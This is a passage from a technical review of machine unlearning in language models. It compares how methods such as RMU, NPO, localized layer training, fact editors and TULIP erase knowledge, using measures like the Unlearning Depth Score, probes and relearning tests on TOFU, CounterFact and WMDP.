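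The lens is also faster than UDS. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it took 26 seconds per 8B model, compared with 184 seconds for UDS. It is a reasonable first check, even though it failed on the "historical fiction" answer.

### Output-level methods compared with RMU

Lee and colleagues picked the best version of each method by a combined score for forgetting, privacy and general ability that didn't include UDS, then calculated UDS for those models. The table also shows J-Access, a measure from *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 398 unlearned models. J-Access resembles the logit lens but first adjusts each hidden state with a linear approximation of the later layers. It measures how accessible words related to the forgotten author are on questions where the model doesn't produce them. A value of 1 means that they are as accessible as in the original model,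 and 0 means as accessible as in the retain model.

| Method | Training signal on the forget set | UDS of selected model (high = erased) | Median J-Access (high = accessible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Own output probabilities, with the correct token suppressed | 0.871 | 0.88 |
| AltPO | DPO towards an alternative answer | 0.816 | 0.75 |
| SimNPO | NPO without a reference model | 0.739 | 0.62 |
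| IdkDPO | DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.686 | 0.59 |
| RMU | Hidden states at one layer | 0.667 | 0.88 |
| NPO | Lower probability of the answer | 0.619 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | Gradient ascent | 0.515 | 0.62 |
| IdkNLL | Ordinary training on "I don't know" | 0.251 | 1.00 |

RMU, which trains on hidden states, is in the middle of the UDS ranking, so it did not erase more knowledge than methods that train on outputs. In the faithfulness test, a score of 0.77 best separated models with the knowledge from models without it, and only UNDIAL and AltPO score above that.

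The two columns rank the methods differently, partly because one describes a single selected model and the other gives a median over many. Song and colleagues compared the two measures on the same models and found a rank correlation of −0.72, so models with more accessible knowledge generally had lower UDS.

Settings affect erasure depth at least as much as the method does. When UDS was included in the selection criteria, the chosen NPO model had a higher learning rate, 0.00005 instead of 0.00002, and its UDS was about 0.818 instead of 0.619. Song and colleagues found gradient difference models with scores of 0.34 and 0.97, and RMU models with scores of 0.17 and 0.99. Neither method therefore has a fixed erasure depth, though these models were chosen for their contrast and don't show what is typical.

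Song and colleagues trained the models further on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. The two models with low UDS recovered 80% and 70% of the tested facts, while the two with high UDS recovered 2.5% and 0%.

Lee and colleagues applied RMU's loss at layer 5, 10 or 15, and this choice limits how much UDS can detect. With the loss at layer 15, training changes only layers 13 to 15, so the earlier hidden states are the same as in the full model and their erasure ratios must be 0. In the "historical fiction" example, layers 13 to 15 account for about 60% of the total Stage 1 drop, estimating the unlisted layers from their neighbours. An RMU model that left the first 13 layers untouched could therefore still score about 0.6 on that question, not far below the 0.667 in the table. With the loss at layer 5, all the layers that count towards the score come after the edit.

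Output-level methods have no such limit. In Kaleem's Qwen3 experiments, NPO lowered the logit lens reading for the correct answer throughout the upper half of the network, to below the level of a model that had never learned it. RMU left part of the signal in the middle layers. Kaleem applied RMU's loss at block 21 of 28 and trained only the MLPs in blocks 18 to 20, so the states before block 18 could not change. NPO mostly failed to meet the original limit on damage to ordinary text, so the NPO models came from a run with a looser limit.

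Even the low readings for NPO don't prove erasure. When Kaleem retrained the models on half of the forgotten people, their answers about the other half improved much more than those of a model that had never learned either half. Some of the knowledge, or at least something that made it easier to relearn, had survived in a form the lens did not detect.

### Erasure depth and the type of question

Erasure can also vary widely within a single model. Lee and colleagues divided the questions by type for one IdkNLL model, which had learned to answer "I don't know":

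| Type of answer | Questions | Mean UDS |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| Description | 162 | 0.042 |
| Book or other title | 88 | 0.038 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |

The overall score is 0.076, and the 21 yes-or-no questions contribute almost half of it. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" changes more layers for these questions because it works as a negation of "yes", but it doesn't negate a name or a title.

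The position of the answer could also explain the gap. "Yes" is the first word of the answer, where the model has learned to begin its refusal. For the other types, the test usually supplies an opening such as "The author's full name is", which takes the model past the point where it would refuse. The hidden states before the name may then be close to the original model's. Adding an opening phrase to the yes-or-no answers would help separate the two explanations.

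Output-based privacy tests check whether someone could tell from a model's outputs that it had trained on a text. They did not distinguish between the IdkNLL models, which all scored about zero even though their UDS ranged from 0.039 to 0.253.

### What a patched state can show

A patched state depends on everything the model computed before it. If an edit removes a fact at layer 8 and nothing later restores it, layers 9 to 15 will also appear erased, even if their weights are unchanged. Hong and colleagues' restorations of late coefficients had the same problem.

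The patches also skip most token positions. The full model keeps its own hidden states at the author's name, and its later attention modules can still copy the fact from there. Replacing the states of early layers may therefore have little effect, which would explain why those layers usually fail the 0.05 threshold. Stage 1 therefore finds layers where the fact has reached the positions that predict the answer. The weights that store the fact could be in much earlier layers, as they are in Meng and colleagues' account of factual recall.

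Kim and colleagues object more generally to patching into a model that already contains the fact, because its later layers may complete the answer by themselves. Stage 1 partly controls for this by measuring how much worse the full model predicts the answer when the patched states come from a model without the fact. But a retain model that strongly predicts the wrong genre may make the correct answer less likely than an unlearned model whose states don't strongly favor any genre. The unlearned model's states would then look as if they contained some of the answer.

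Capping the ratio at 1 hides excessive suppression. If the Stage 1 drop is 4 and the Stage 2 drop is 10, the layer still counts as perfectly erased. Kaleem's results suggest this is a realistic concern. On Qwen3, RMU made the correct birthplace about 3,000 times less likely than in a model that had never learned it, a gap of about 8 natural-log units. For NPO, the gap was at least 23 units. Someone comparing the unlearned model with a retain model could detect the suppression from the output probabilities alone.

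A high or steady UDS doesn't guarantee that knowledge will stay hidden. When Song and colleagues trained models to lower their J-Access scores directly, the share of facts that returned after further training rose from 28% to 39%, while UDS stayed between 0.75 and 0.78.

The need for a retain model seriously limits the score's practical use, because training one is too expensive for most real data. Lee and colleagues found that Stage 2 alone ranked the 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full score did, with a rank correlation of 0.994. Without Stage 1, however, there is no reference level for complete erasure, so one can tell which of two models forgot more but not whether either forgot enough.

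The evidence that the score measures unlearning also comes mainly from a 1B model and facts about invented authors. The tests at 3B and 8B used models that had never seen some of the data, not models that had unlearned it. The models learned these facts by fine-tuning on a small set of questions and answers, whereas a model learns about a famous book from many different texts during pretraining. Knowledge from pretraining may be spread over more layers and easier to retrieve in other ways.

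## Confining unlearning to located layers and components

One simple unlearning strategy is to train only the layers that still hold a fact and freeze the rest. This limits the damage and might also remove more of the knowledge, because training can no longer succeed by changing other parts of the network. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit, but another way of locating knowledge could still work better.

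### Looking a fact up and writing it out

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that the result of confining unlearning to located components depends on what one looks for when locating them. Like Meng and colleagues, they divide fact recall into a lookup stage, in which early and middle MLPs add information such as an athlete's sport, and an extraction stage, in which later attention heads and MLPs turn that information into a prediction.

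Most localization methods score a component by its effect on the final answer, an approach Guo, Syed and colleagues call output tracing. They tested causal tracing and attribution patching, a fast linear approximation to activation patching. A component that only writes out the answer can score highly under either method.

They found the lookup MLPs in two other ways. For sports, they trained linear probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's hidden states, then picked the layers where accuracy rose fastest. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such a probe, so they used path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another. They first identified the heads and MLPs that act directly on the final logits, then the earlier MLPs that most influence the answer through those components.

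They fine-tuned only the selected components, using a loss that trains the model to give the new answers while preserving its other factual knowledge and its performance on ordinary text. For comparison, they also trained the whole model, all the MLPs, random components and random MLPs. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections had the same number of parameters.

### Multiple-choice questions, probes and retraining

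The sports data cover 1,567 athletes in basketball, baseball and football. In one task, the model had to forget the sport of every basketball player. The table gives accuracy in per cent; lower is better in the first two columns and higher is better in the last two. The multiple-choice questions offered four sports.

| Components trained | Basketball players, usual prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
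|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |

Training only the components chosen by attribution patching stopped the model from giving the right sport on the usual prompt, but it still picked that sport in 77% of multiple-choice questions. Training only the lookup MLPs worked in both formats, as did training the whole model, which left multiple-choice accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. The table is therefore much stronger evidence against using output tracing to choose components than it is for training only the lookup MLPs.

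Training the lookup MLPs had a clearer advantage when the task was to give 16 or 64 chosen athletes a different sport. On multiple-choice questions, models trained this way picked the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models trained with any other selection. When the task was to change the sport of all the athletes in one sport to golf, most selections did about equally well. On CounterFact, the lookup edits transferred best to multiple-choice questions and generally also to paraphrases, and they caused slightly fewer errors on neighbouring facts.

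Guo, Syed and colleagues then trained the edited models on the original sports of half the chosen athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited in the components selected by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the original answers, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup MLPs. Guessing among three sports would give about a third, so the 20% does not mean that a fifth of the facts survived. The appendix describes the whole-model and random baselines as "competitive" on this test. On CounterFact, no selection recovered more than 7%, so there was little room for the selections to differ.

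They also trained probes on athletes whose sport had not changed, then applied them to the edited athletes. After output-tracing edits, the probes still detected the original sport in early layers with nearly 100% accuracy. After lookup edits, the probes detected the original sport less often and the new sport in earlier layers. Part of this difference comes from which layers each method trained, because changing a late layer cannot alter the hidden states before it. In Gemma-7B, both forms of output tracing picked mainly late MLPs. In Gemma-2-9B, where causal tracing also picked some early MLPs, training the whole model or all its MLPs gave results close to those of the lookup edits.

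The learning rate doesn't explain why the lookup edits outperformed causal tracing. In the 64-athlete task, causal tracing used the same rate as the lookup edits on Gemma-7B and a higher one on the other two models. Whole-model training trailed the lookup edits by less, and its lower rate on two of the three models could account for some of that gap.

### Why output tracing did no better than training everything

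The proposed explanation is that output tracing tends to select components from the extraction stage. Changing how the model writes out a sport is enough to stop it from completing "plays the sport of", but the hidden state at the athlete's name still encodes basketball. A multiple-choice question can draw on that information by another route, and further training can repair the original route. Training the whole model can also suppress the answer at the extraction stage, but it can change the lookup MLPs as well.

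Attribution patching fits this account well. For 16 CounterFact facts, it selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs but only 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing fits less well, since it selected 30% of the extraction weights and 36% of the lookup weights.

Guo, Syed and colleagues also trained masks that set about six million weights to zero, and measured the share removed from each type of component. Whole-model masks removed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads, 0.12% in the extraction MLPs and 0.10% in the lookup MLPs. With causal tracing, the masks removed 0.11%, 0.15% and 0.13%, respectively. The differences between the two kinds of MLP are small, and causal tracing removed a smaller share of the extraction heads than of the lookup MLPs. Setting weights to zero is also a different intervention from fine-tuning them. The mask counts are therefore only weak evidence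 for the explanation.

### A test where the location is known

A localized unlearning method might fail because it targets the wrong part of the model or because which part it targets doesn't matter. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) separated these possibilities in experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct, using the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset.

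They first tested three existing methods, which rank MLP value vectors by activation strength (Activations), gradients (MemFlex) or estimated influence on forgetting and retention (WAGLE). They applied NPO to the top 10% of vectors in each ranking and to a random 10%. To compare the full trade-off between forgetting and retention, they mixed the original and unlearned models' weights in different proportions, plotted the results, and measured the area under the curve. Random selection scored 0.529 on Llama and 0.582 on OLMo, higher than all three methods, although WAGLE came close on Llama with 0.525.

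For the controlled test, they decided in advance where the knowledge would go:

1. They trained a model on the retain set, using all its weights.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set. Everything the model learned from the forget set therefore came from changes to these vectors.
3. They unlearned the forget set twice, starting from the same model. One run could change only the vectors that had learned it (the "oracle" condition), and the other only a separate random 10%.

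The table shows the area under the curve, averaged over five random seeds. WGA is a version of gradient ascent that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently.

| Method | Llama, oracle | Llama, random | OLMo, oracle | OLMo, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

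No pair of averages differed by more than 0.007, and every p-value was above 0.3. With only five seeds, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely on this measure. The RMU rows are a weaker test because the loss was computed at layer 21, so vectors in later layers received no gradient in either condition.

A second measure, forget quality at the point where general utility had fallen to 95% of its original value, also showed no significant differences. The scores ranged from about −8.6 to −14.3, where 0 would mean that TOFU's statistical test found no difference from a retain model. None of the methods had come close to complete forgetting by that point, so this comparison doesn't establish whether location would matter for a more thorough method.

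A loss on the model's final outputs guides the change to each weight only indirectly, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues also trained the MLP outputs in every layer to match those of the retain model. The random vectors reproduced these outputs about as well as the vectors that had learned the facts. The researchers conclude that effective unlearning does not depend on one fixed set of parameters.

Changing one neuron in an MLP can cancel another neuron's contribution, because the MLP adds up the contributions of many neurons. Suppose one neuron adds (0, 1) to the hidden state when a question mentions a certain author, and another neuron in the same layer has a coefficient of 0.5 on that question. Adding (0, −2) to the second neuron's value vector cancels the first neuron's contribution exactly. This edit will also harm the model's answers to any other question that activates the second neuron,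 but training can limit the harm by spreading the correction over many neurons.

### Do the two findings conflict?

These two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Guo, Syed and colleagues compared whole MLPs in different layers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues compared two random sets of value vectors scattered through the network, so each set almost certainly included many vectors in every layer. Editing early layers could be important even if it doesn't matter which neurons within them are edited.

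The two studies also measured benefits differently. Guo, Syed and colleagues found that different selections performed about equally well in the editing tasks on the usual prompts. The advantage of the lookup MLPs appeared with multiple-choice questions, probes and later training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues' controlled test included none of these. It compared answers, probabilities and how much of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest.

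The main disagreement is over whether finding where knowledge is stored makes unlearning better. Lee, Hwang and colleagues' result suggests that even perfect localization doesn't help, at least for facts stored in scattered neurons. Choosing the right stage of processing might still help. They also acknowledge that their artificial way of storing facts limits the result, because ordinary training updates all the weights at once.

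In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test that does include later training. They taught 1B and 7B OLMo models personal details of invented people during continued pretraining. They divided the people into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set. An oracle method then applied gradient difference only to the weights assigned to the forget groups.

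On email addresses, the oracle forgot slightly more than SimNPO, the strongest ordinary method, and did less damage to general ability. It also leaked the fewest forgotten addresses after further training on other personal data. But SimNPO achieved almost the same forgetting without concentrating on the right weights. Its localization score was 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the oracle, where 0.5 means no preference for those weights. For numerical details, such as phone numbers, the forgetting from both methods held up equally well after further training.

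Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise localization makes unlearning more durable. But their main comparison is between gradient difference on the right weights and methods with different objectives. It lacks Lee, Hwang and colleagues' central control, which applies the same objective to a random set of weights of equal size. Boglioni and colleagues' design also stores the details of the forget and retain groups in separate weights, so training only the forget weights automatically protects the retain weights. In Lee, Hwang and colleagues' models, the retain set had trained every weight, including the oracle's, so the oracle had no such advantage.

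Some evidence comes from knowledge that models acquired in ordinary pretraining. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) located value vectors associated with hundreds of concepts in two models. Existing unlearning methods barely altered these vectors, while directly disabling them removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. This shows that editing the located vectors can be enough to remove knowledge. It does not show whether editing other vectors would work as well, a question that Lee, Hwang and colleagues' control bears on.

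### Choosing layers in practice

Developers still have to decide which layers to train. Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used causal tracing to choose them for a competition in which 1B and 7B OLMo models had to forget documents and personal details. They traced 125 questions about personal details and found the strongest effects in layers 0 to 5. They then trained only those layers, raising the weight on the retain set whenever the loss on that set grew.

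The entry came second among the 1B models, and the abstract reports that it kept 88% of the original MMLU accuracy. That figure means little, because accuracy fell from about 27% to 24% on questions where guessing gives 25%. The 7B model started well above chance, and its accuracy fell from 50.9% to 27.5%, so training only early layers did not protect its general knowledge.

A shorter experiment on the 7B model compared different parts of the network after eight passes through the public data. The first two columns of numbers give the percentage of questions answered with an exact match.

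| Part trained | Forget set | Retain set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.0 | 34.1 | 39.1 |
| Layers 0–5, attention and MLPs | 14.7 | 94.6 | 41.0 |
| Layers 0–5, MLPs only | 29.2 | 83.9 | 47.7 |
| Layers 0–5, attention only | 61.4 | 95.8 | 47.2 |

Freezing the later layers preserved performance on the retain set far better but barely helped MMLU. Training only the MLPs kept more of the MMLU score, but the model forgot less. The models in these rows forgot different amounts, so some of the preserved performance may come from weaker unlearning. Agrawal and Huang also didn't report the same experiment on another group of six layers, so it's unclear whether tracing had found especially good ones.

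Gradients can also be used to choose which layers to unlearn in. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds up the absolute gradients of the prediction loss on the forget set in each layer and calls the result "knowledge density". It then groups neighbouring layers into blocks and selects the blocks with the highest totals.

However, the gradients rise sharply in the last two layers. Guo, Wen and colleagues suspect that this reflects the layers' role in producing the output, so they exclude any block that contains them. The exclusion is sensible, but it implies that a large gradient does not always mean stored knowledge, so the gradients may also be misleading in the blocks they keep.

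The method then tries to keep training from hiding the knowledge elsewhere. After an initial round of gradient difference on the whole model, it puts one selected block back into the original model, freezes everything else and trains that block again. The other layers still process the unwanted facts as before, so only the block can change the answer. The method then returns the retrained block to the unlearned model.

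The table shows accuracy on the forgotten questions for an 8B Llama model, first after unlearning and then after retraining on a separate part of the forget set.

| Method | Birth years of invented people | WMDP | Years of historical events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.3 | 65.6 | 63.2 |
| Gradient difference | 64.9 / 80.2 | 30.5 / 62.4 | 25.9 / 68.3 |
| RMU | 36.3 / 88.5 | 29.9 / 64.9 | 24.2 / 68.3 |
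| Block re-insertion | 36.9 / 43.9 | 29.2 / 38.8 | 25.9 / 36.0 |

In the WMDP and historical results, all three methods seem equally successful until retraining. On Zephyr-7B, re-insertion's advantage disappeared for the invented birth years, where accuracy after retraining was 47.1% with re-insertion and 46.5% with ordinary gradient difference. Re-insertion also adds rounds of training to gradient difference, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right blocks.

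### Fact editors as unlearning tools

ROME and MEMIT already confine their changes to a few MLP matrices, so one could use them to replace an unwanted answer with a neutral one. In *ZeroUnlearn*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with both methods and with AlphaEdit, a related editor that restricts each update to directions that the keys of preserved facts don't use. They traced 1,000 prompts to find a run of MLP layers with strong effects and chose their target layers from that run.

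ZeroUnlearn maps the key of each unwanted fact to the representation of an end-of-text token. It also makes the new MLP output at right angles to the old one by multiplying the MLP's last matrix by another matrix that removes the directions of the old outputs. If the old output were (0, 2), for example, the edited MLP could still produce (1, 0) but not (1, 1).

The multiplication removes those directions from the MLP's output on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the forgotten facts. With 50 facts and thousands of directions, the loss may have little effect on the model. For larger sets, Lin and colleagues use a version called ZeroUnlearn-GD, which instead adds a trained update to the matrix and, like AlphaEdit, is designed to leave the keys of general knowledge unaffected.

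They used each method to remove 1,000 CounterFact facts from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The first two columns give the original answer's average probability in per cent, and the third gives accuracy on neighbouring facts.

| Method | Original answer | Original answer, paraphrased prompt | Neighbours | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 22.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 12.9 |
| ROME | 21.9 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 12.9 |
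| MEMIT | 13.8 | 14.5 | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 12.8 |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0.0 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 63.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Above 1,000 |

The editors preserve performance on ordinary text much better than gradient ascent does, but accuracy on neighbouring facts falls as forgetting becomes more complete. ZeroUnlearn-GD loses about 40% of that accuracy while perplexity hardly changes, so measuring only perplexity would miss most of the damage. ROME's row is suspicious because 1,000 requests changed almost nothing here, whereas repeated ROME edits damaged models in earlier studies. The row may reflect a setup that barely applied the edits more than it reflects what ROME can do.

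On zsRE, even ZeroUnlearn-GD lowered the original answer's probability only from 33.8% to 25.3%, while accuracy on neighbours fell from 29.6% to 25.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning gave similar results, 25.1% and 24.6%, but its perplexity was 15.6 rather than 13.6.

AlphaEdit was similarly limited on the invented personal details in Boglioni and colleagues' study. It produced the least forgetting of the methods they tested, and stronger settings lowered performance on the forget and retain sets almost equally. They attribute this to the similar structure of the two sets. Questions about two people's personal details probably produce overlapping keys. If so, updating one matrix would affect the answers about both people, even in a well-chosen layer.

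## Choosing the layer for each input: TULIP

RMU and the localized methods each use one set of layers for every forgotten fact. In September 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed TULIP, which chooses a layer separately for each token of each forgotten answer. They also applied the losses of older methods at the layers TULIP chooses. This helps to separate the effect of the type of loss from the effect of its location, which earlier comparisons mixed together.

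### Grafting an answer into a model that never learned it

The argument for TULIP starts from an experiment with two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The full model was trained on all of TOFU, while the retain model was trained without the data on 5% of the invented authors. For each token of a forgotten answer, Kim and colleagues gave both models the question and the answer up to that point. They then copied the full model's hidden state at the last position in one layer into the same layer and position in the retain model, and ran the retain model's remaining layers.

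The retain model on its own predicted 61% of these tokens correctly, presumably because much of an answer is ordinary wording such as "The author's full name is". It predicted 100% with the grafted state.

A perfect score would be unremarkable for a graft at the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the output matrix remain, so how early the graft starts to work is more informative. Kim and colleagues define each token's boundary as the earliest layer where the graft succeeds and keeps succeeding at every later layer. If it works at layer 10, fails at layers 11 to 13 and works from layer 14 onwards, the boundary is layer 14. They call the computation up to the boundary "formation" and everything after it "readout". The boundary varied widely among the tokens that the retain model could not predict unaided.

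This design avoids the problem with causal tracing and the Unlearning Depth Score, which patch states into a model that already stores the fact. The retain model has no information about the missing authors, so if the graft makes it produce a name it could not produce before, the name must have come from the grafted state. The result also shows that readout needs no information specific to these authors. A retain model is the ideal result of unlearning, so Kim and colleagues conclude that unlearning should disrupt formation and leave readout alone.

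However, the graft replaces only the state at the last position, as do the patches in the Unlearning Depth Score. The boundary therefore marks where the answer has become available for prediction, not where the weights store it. Formation in this sense includes the lookup stage that Guo, Syed and colleagues tried to edit and much of what they call extraction.

### Estimating the boundary without a retain model

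Developers rarely have a retain model, so TULIP estimates the boundary with the logit lens:

boundary(x) = the smallest l such that W · norm(hₖ) ranks t first for every k ≥ l

Here x is the text so far and t is the next token of the answer. The estimate needs only the model to be edited.

The logit lens can give a misleading picture of intermediate states. A common remedy is the tuned lens, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a translation trained for each layer so that its predictions match the model's final output. The tuned lens often detects factual information at earlier layers than the logit lens does.

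For TULIP, a lens that finds the answer early can be a drawback. Kim and colleagues used the grafting experiment to label each hidden state as before the boundary or at or beyond it, then checked how well three lenses separated the two groups. The ordinary logit lens did better than two trained lenses, the tuned lens and the J-lens. Kim and colleagues suggest that the trained lenses predict the answer before the model has finished forming it. The test measures how well each lens ranks the states, but it doesn't show how many layers the estimated boundary is usually off by.

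The rule also gives no boundary for a token that the model doesn't rank first at the output. This hardly matters on TOFU, where the full model has memorised the answers. But there must be many such tokens in the WMDP experiments, which train on scientific papers and computer code.

### The orthogonality loss

At the estimated boundary, TULIP tries to make the normalised hidden state perpendicular to the answer token's row of the output matrix, wₜ:

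L_forget = E_forget[ cos²( norm(h), wₜ ) ]

If the normalised state is (3, 4) and wₜ is (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the loss is 0.36. Moving the state to (0, 5) lowers the loss to zero. Moving it further, to (−3, 4), raises the loss to 0.36 again, so TULIP's loss does not reward pushing the answer's score far below zero at that layer. Output penalties such as gradient ascent do reward this.

The forgetting gradient stops at the boundary layer because a loss on a hidden state has no gradient in later layers. But the boundary differs between tokens. If one token's boundary is layer 12 and another's is layer 25, unlearning the second can change layers 13 to 25, which the model uses to read out the first. Over a whole forget set, TULIP can therefore change most of the network.

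Many retained answers also contain the same tokens as forgotten ones. Kim, Shen and colleagues, in *Break the Output Geometry for Large Language Model Unlearning*, report that the way a token's logit builds up across layers depends more on the token than on the question. Suppressing "Tokyo" as one author's birthplace could therefore make the model less likely to say "Tokyo" elsewhere. TULIP's retain term tries to prevent such damage by penalising changes to the hidden states of retain text in every layer:

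L_retain = E_retain[ (1/N) Σₗ ‖hₗ − hₗ,ref‖² ]

N is the number of layers. The full loss is λL_forget + L_retain, and λ is the only setting that Kim and colleagues tuned for TULIP.

### Results on TOFU and WMDP

The comparison includes three output-level methods, including RMU and LUNAR. In LUNAR, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) shift the MLP output on text the model should forget towards its average value on prompts that the model already declines to answer. They train only the last matrix of one MLP, and choose the layer by generating replies and checking which layer gives the most suitable refusals.

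In the TOFU columns, the first number is forget quality, the p-value of a test for differences between the unlearned model and the retain model. A high value means the test found little difference. The second number is utility, which measures word overlap with correct answers about retained authors, real authors and world facts. The TOFU results are averages over three runs with Llama-3.1-8B. The WMDP columns give Zephyr-7B's percentage accuracy on the dangerous topic and on MMLU.

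| Method | TOFU, 5% forgotten | TOFU, 10% forgotten | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 64.7 / 58.9 | 42.7 / 58.8 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.00 / 0.79 | 49.8 / 48.2 | 27.7 / 55.9 |
| NPO | 0.24 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.94 | 50.2 / 48.4 | 36.1 / 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 0.04 / 0.88 | 0.00 / 0.93 | 46.0 / 50.5 | 26.8 / 56.3 |
| RMU | 0.14 / 0.94 | 0.04 / 0.94 | 45.2 / 51.2 | 34.9 / 57.8 |
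| LUNAR | 0.54 / 0.84 | 0.16 / 0.87 | 55.3 / 52.7 | 40.8 / 57.5 |
| TULIP | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.72 / 0.94 | 37.0 / 52.8 | 26.7 / 58.5 |

TULIP leads clearly on TOFU with this model, but with Llama-3.2-3B its forget quality on the 10% task was 0.16, compared with 0.37 for LUNAR. Scores on tasks of different sizes are also hard to compare. The 1% task has 40 questions and the 10% task has 400, so the larger test can detect differences the smaller one would miss. Part of the drop in forget quality on larger tasks may come from this greater sensitivity rather than from worse unlearning.

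LUNAR is at a disadvantage on this measure because it is designed to produce refusals, while a retain model usually makes up an answer. When asked to name a geology author born in Karachi, the original model answered "Hina Ameen" and the retain model made up "Anaya Jehangir". LUNAR's model replied that the name was not provided. TULIP's model also answered "Anaya Jehangir", as one might hope if unlearning had removed the correct name and left the rest of the computation intact.

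The WMDP comparison is less convincing because its RMU baseline is weak, so it doesn't show that TULIP beats a well-tuned RMU. Earlier studies of Zephyr-7B found that RMU lowered biology accuracy to about 29–31% with MMLU at about 57%, which is better than TULIP's result on both measures. Kim and colleagues searched for RMU's layer only between 20 and 25, with steering coefficients from 2 to 7, but Dang and colleagues had found that RMU with a coefficient of 6.5 largely fails on this model from layer 11 onwards. Kim and colleagues' retain data were also closer to the dangerous topics, which makes selective forgetting harder, so their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

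### One layer for everything, or the boundary plus an offset

To test whether choosing a layer for each token helps, Kim and colleagues applied TULIP's loss at the same layer for every token on the 5% TOFU task, and tried different layers. Utility stayed stable across most layers. Forget quality peaked near the second-to-last layer, but even there it was lower than when choosing a layer for each token.

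A peak so close to the output is surprising for a method meant to spare the readout layers. Kim and colleagues point out that a loss near the output can reach the formation layers of more tokens, which improves forgetting until the damage to readout outweighs the gain. The sweep therefore varies both where the loss is computed and how many layers that loss can train.

A different method worked best at other layers. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), interventions at layers 9 and 16 nearly eliminated recall of the forget set, while those at layer 30 had little effect and those at layer 2 damaged the model's other languages. The best layer seems to depend on more than where the knowledge is. In a controlled experiment, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly found that accurate localization does not by itself identify where a particular unlearning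 loss should act.

The second test kept a separate layer for each token but shifted all of them by the same number of layers. Forget quality was highest with no shift. If the loss is applied before the boundary, the state may have little alignment with wₜ, so the loss has little to remove and later layers can still build up the answer. If it is applied after the boundary, the loss also changes readout layers.

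The offset test shows that the estimated boundary has to be about right on average, and that varying the layer is not enough. It doesn't show that each token needs its own boundary. Shuffling the estimated boundaries among the tokens would test this, because it would keep the same mix of layers but break the match between token and layer.

### Moving the older losses

The most useful experiment applies the older methods' losses at the layers TULIP selects. Kim and colleagues left out LUNAR, which trains one layer's MLP in isolation. The results come from one run on the 5% TOFU task with Llama-3.1-8B.

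| Method | Utility, usual location | Utility, per-token layer | Forget quality, usual location | Forget quality, per-token layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.797 | 0.944 | 0.0000000036 | 0.00012 |
| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |
| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 0.394 |
| TULIP | – | 0.937 | – | 0.997 |

The retain model's utility is 0.943, so the moved versions of all three output-level losses preserved utility about as well as possible on this measure.

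RMU needs only a hidden state, so it can use the state from any layer. Gradient difference and NPO need probabilities, which a model normally produces only at the output. Kim and colleagues don't spell out how they computed these losses at an inner layer, but the logit lens offers a natural way:

pₗ(t|x) = softmax( W · norm(hₗ) ) at token t

One would then use this probability in the usual NPO loss. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with boundaries at layers 12 and 24, where the lens gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The answer's probability in the loss would be their product, 0.72. The first token's gradient would stop at layer 12 and the second's at layer 24, provided that the output matrix and the final normalisation stay frozen.

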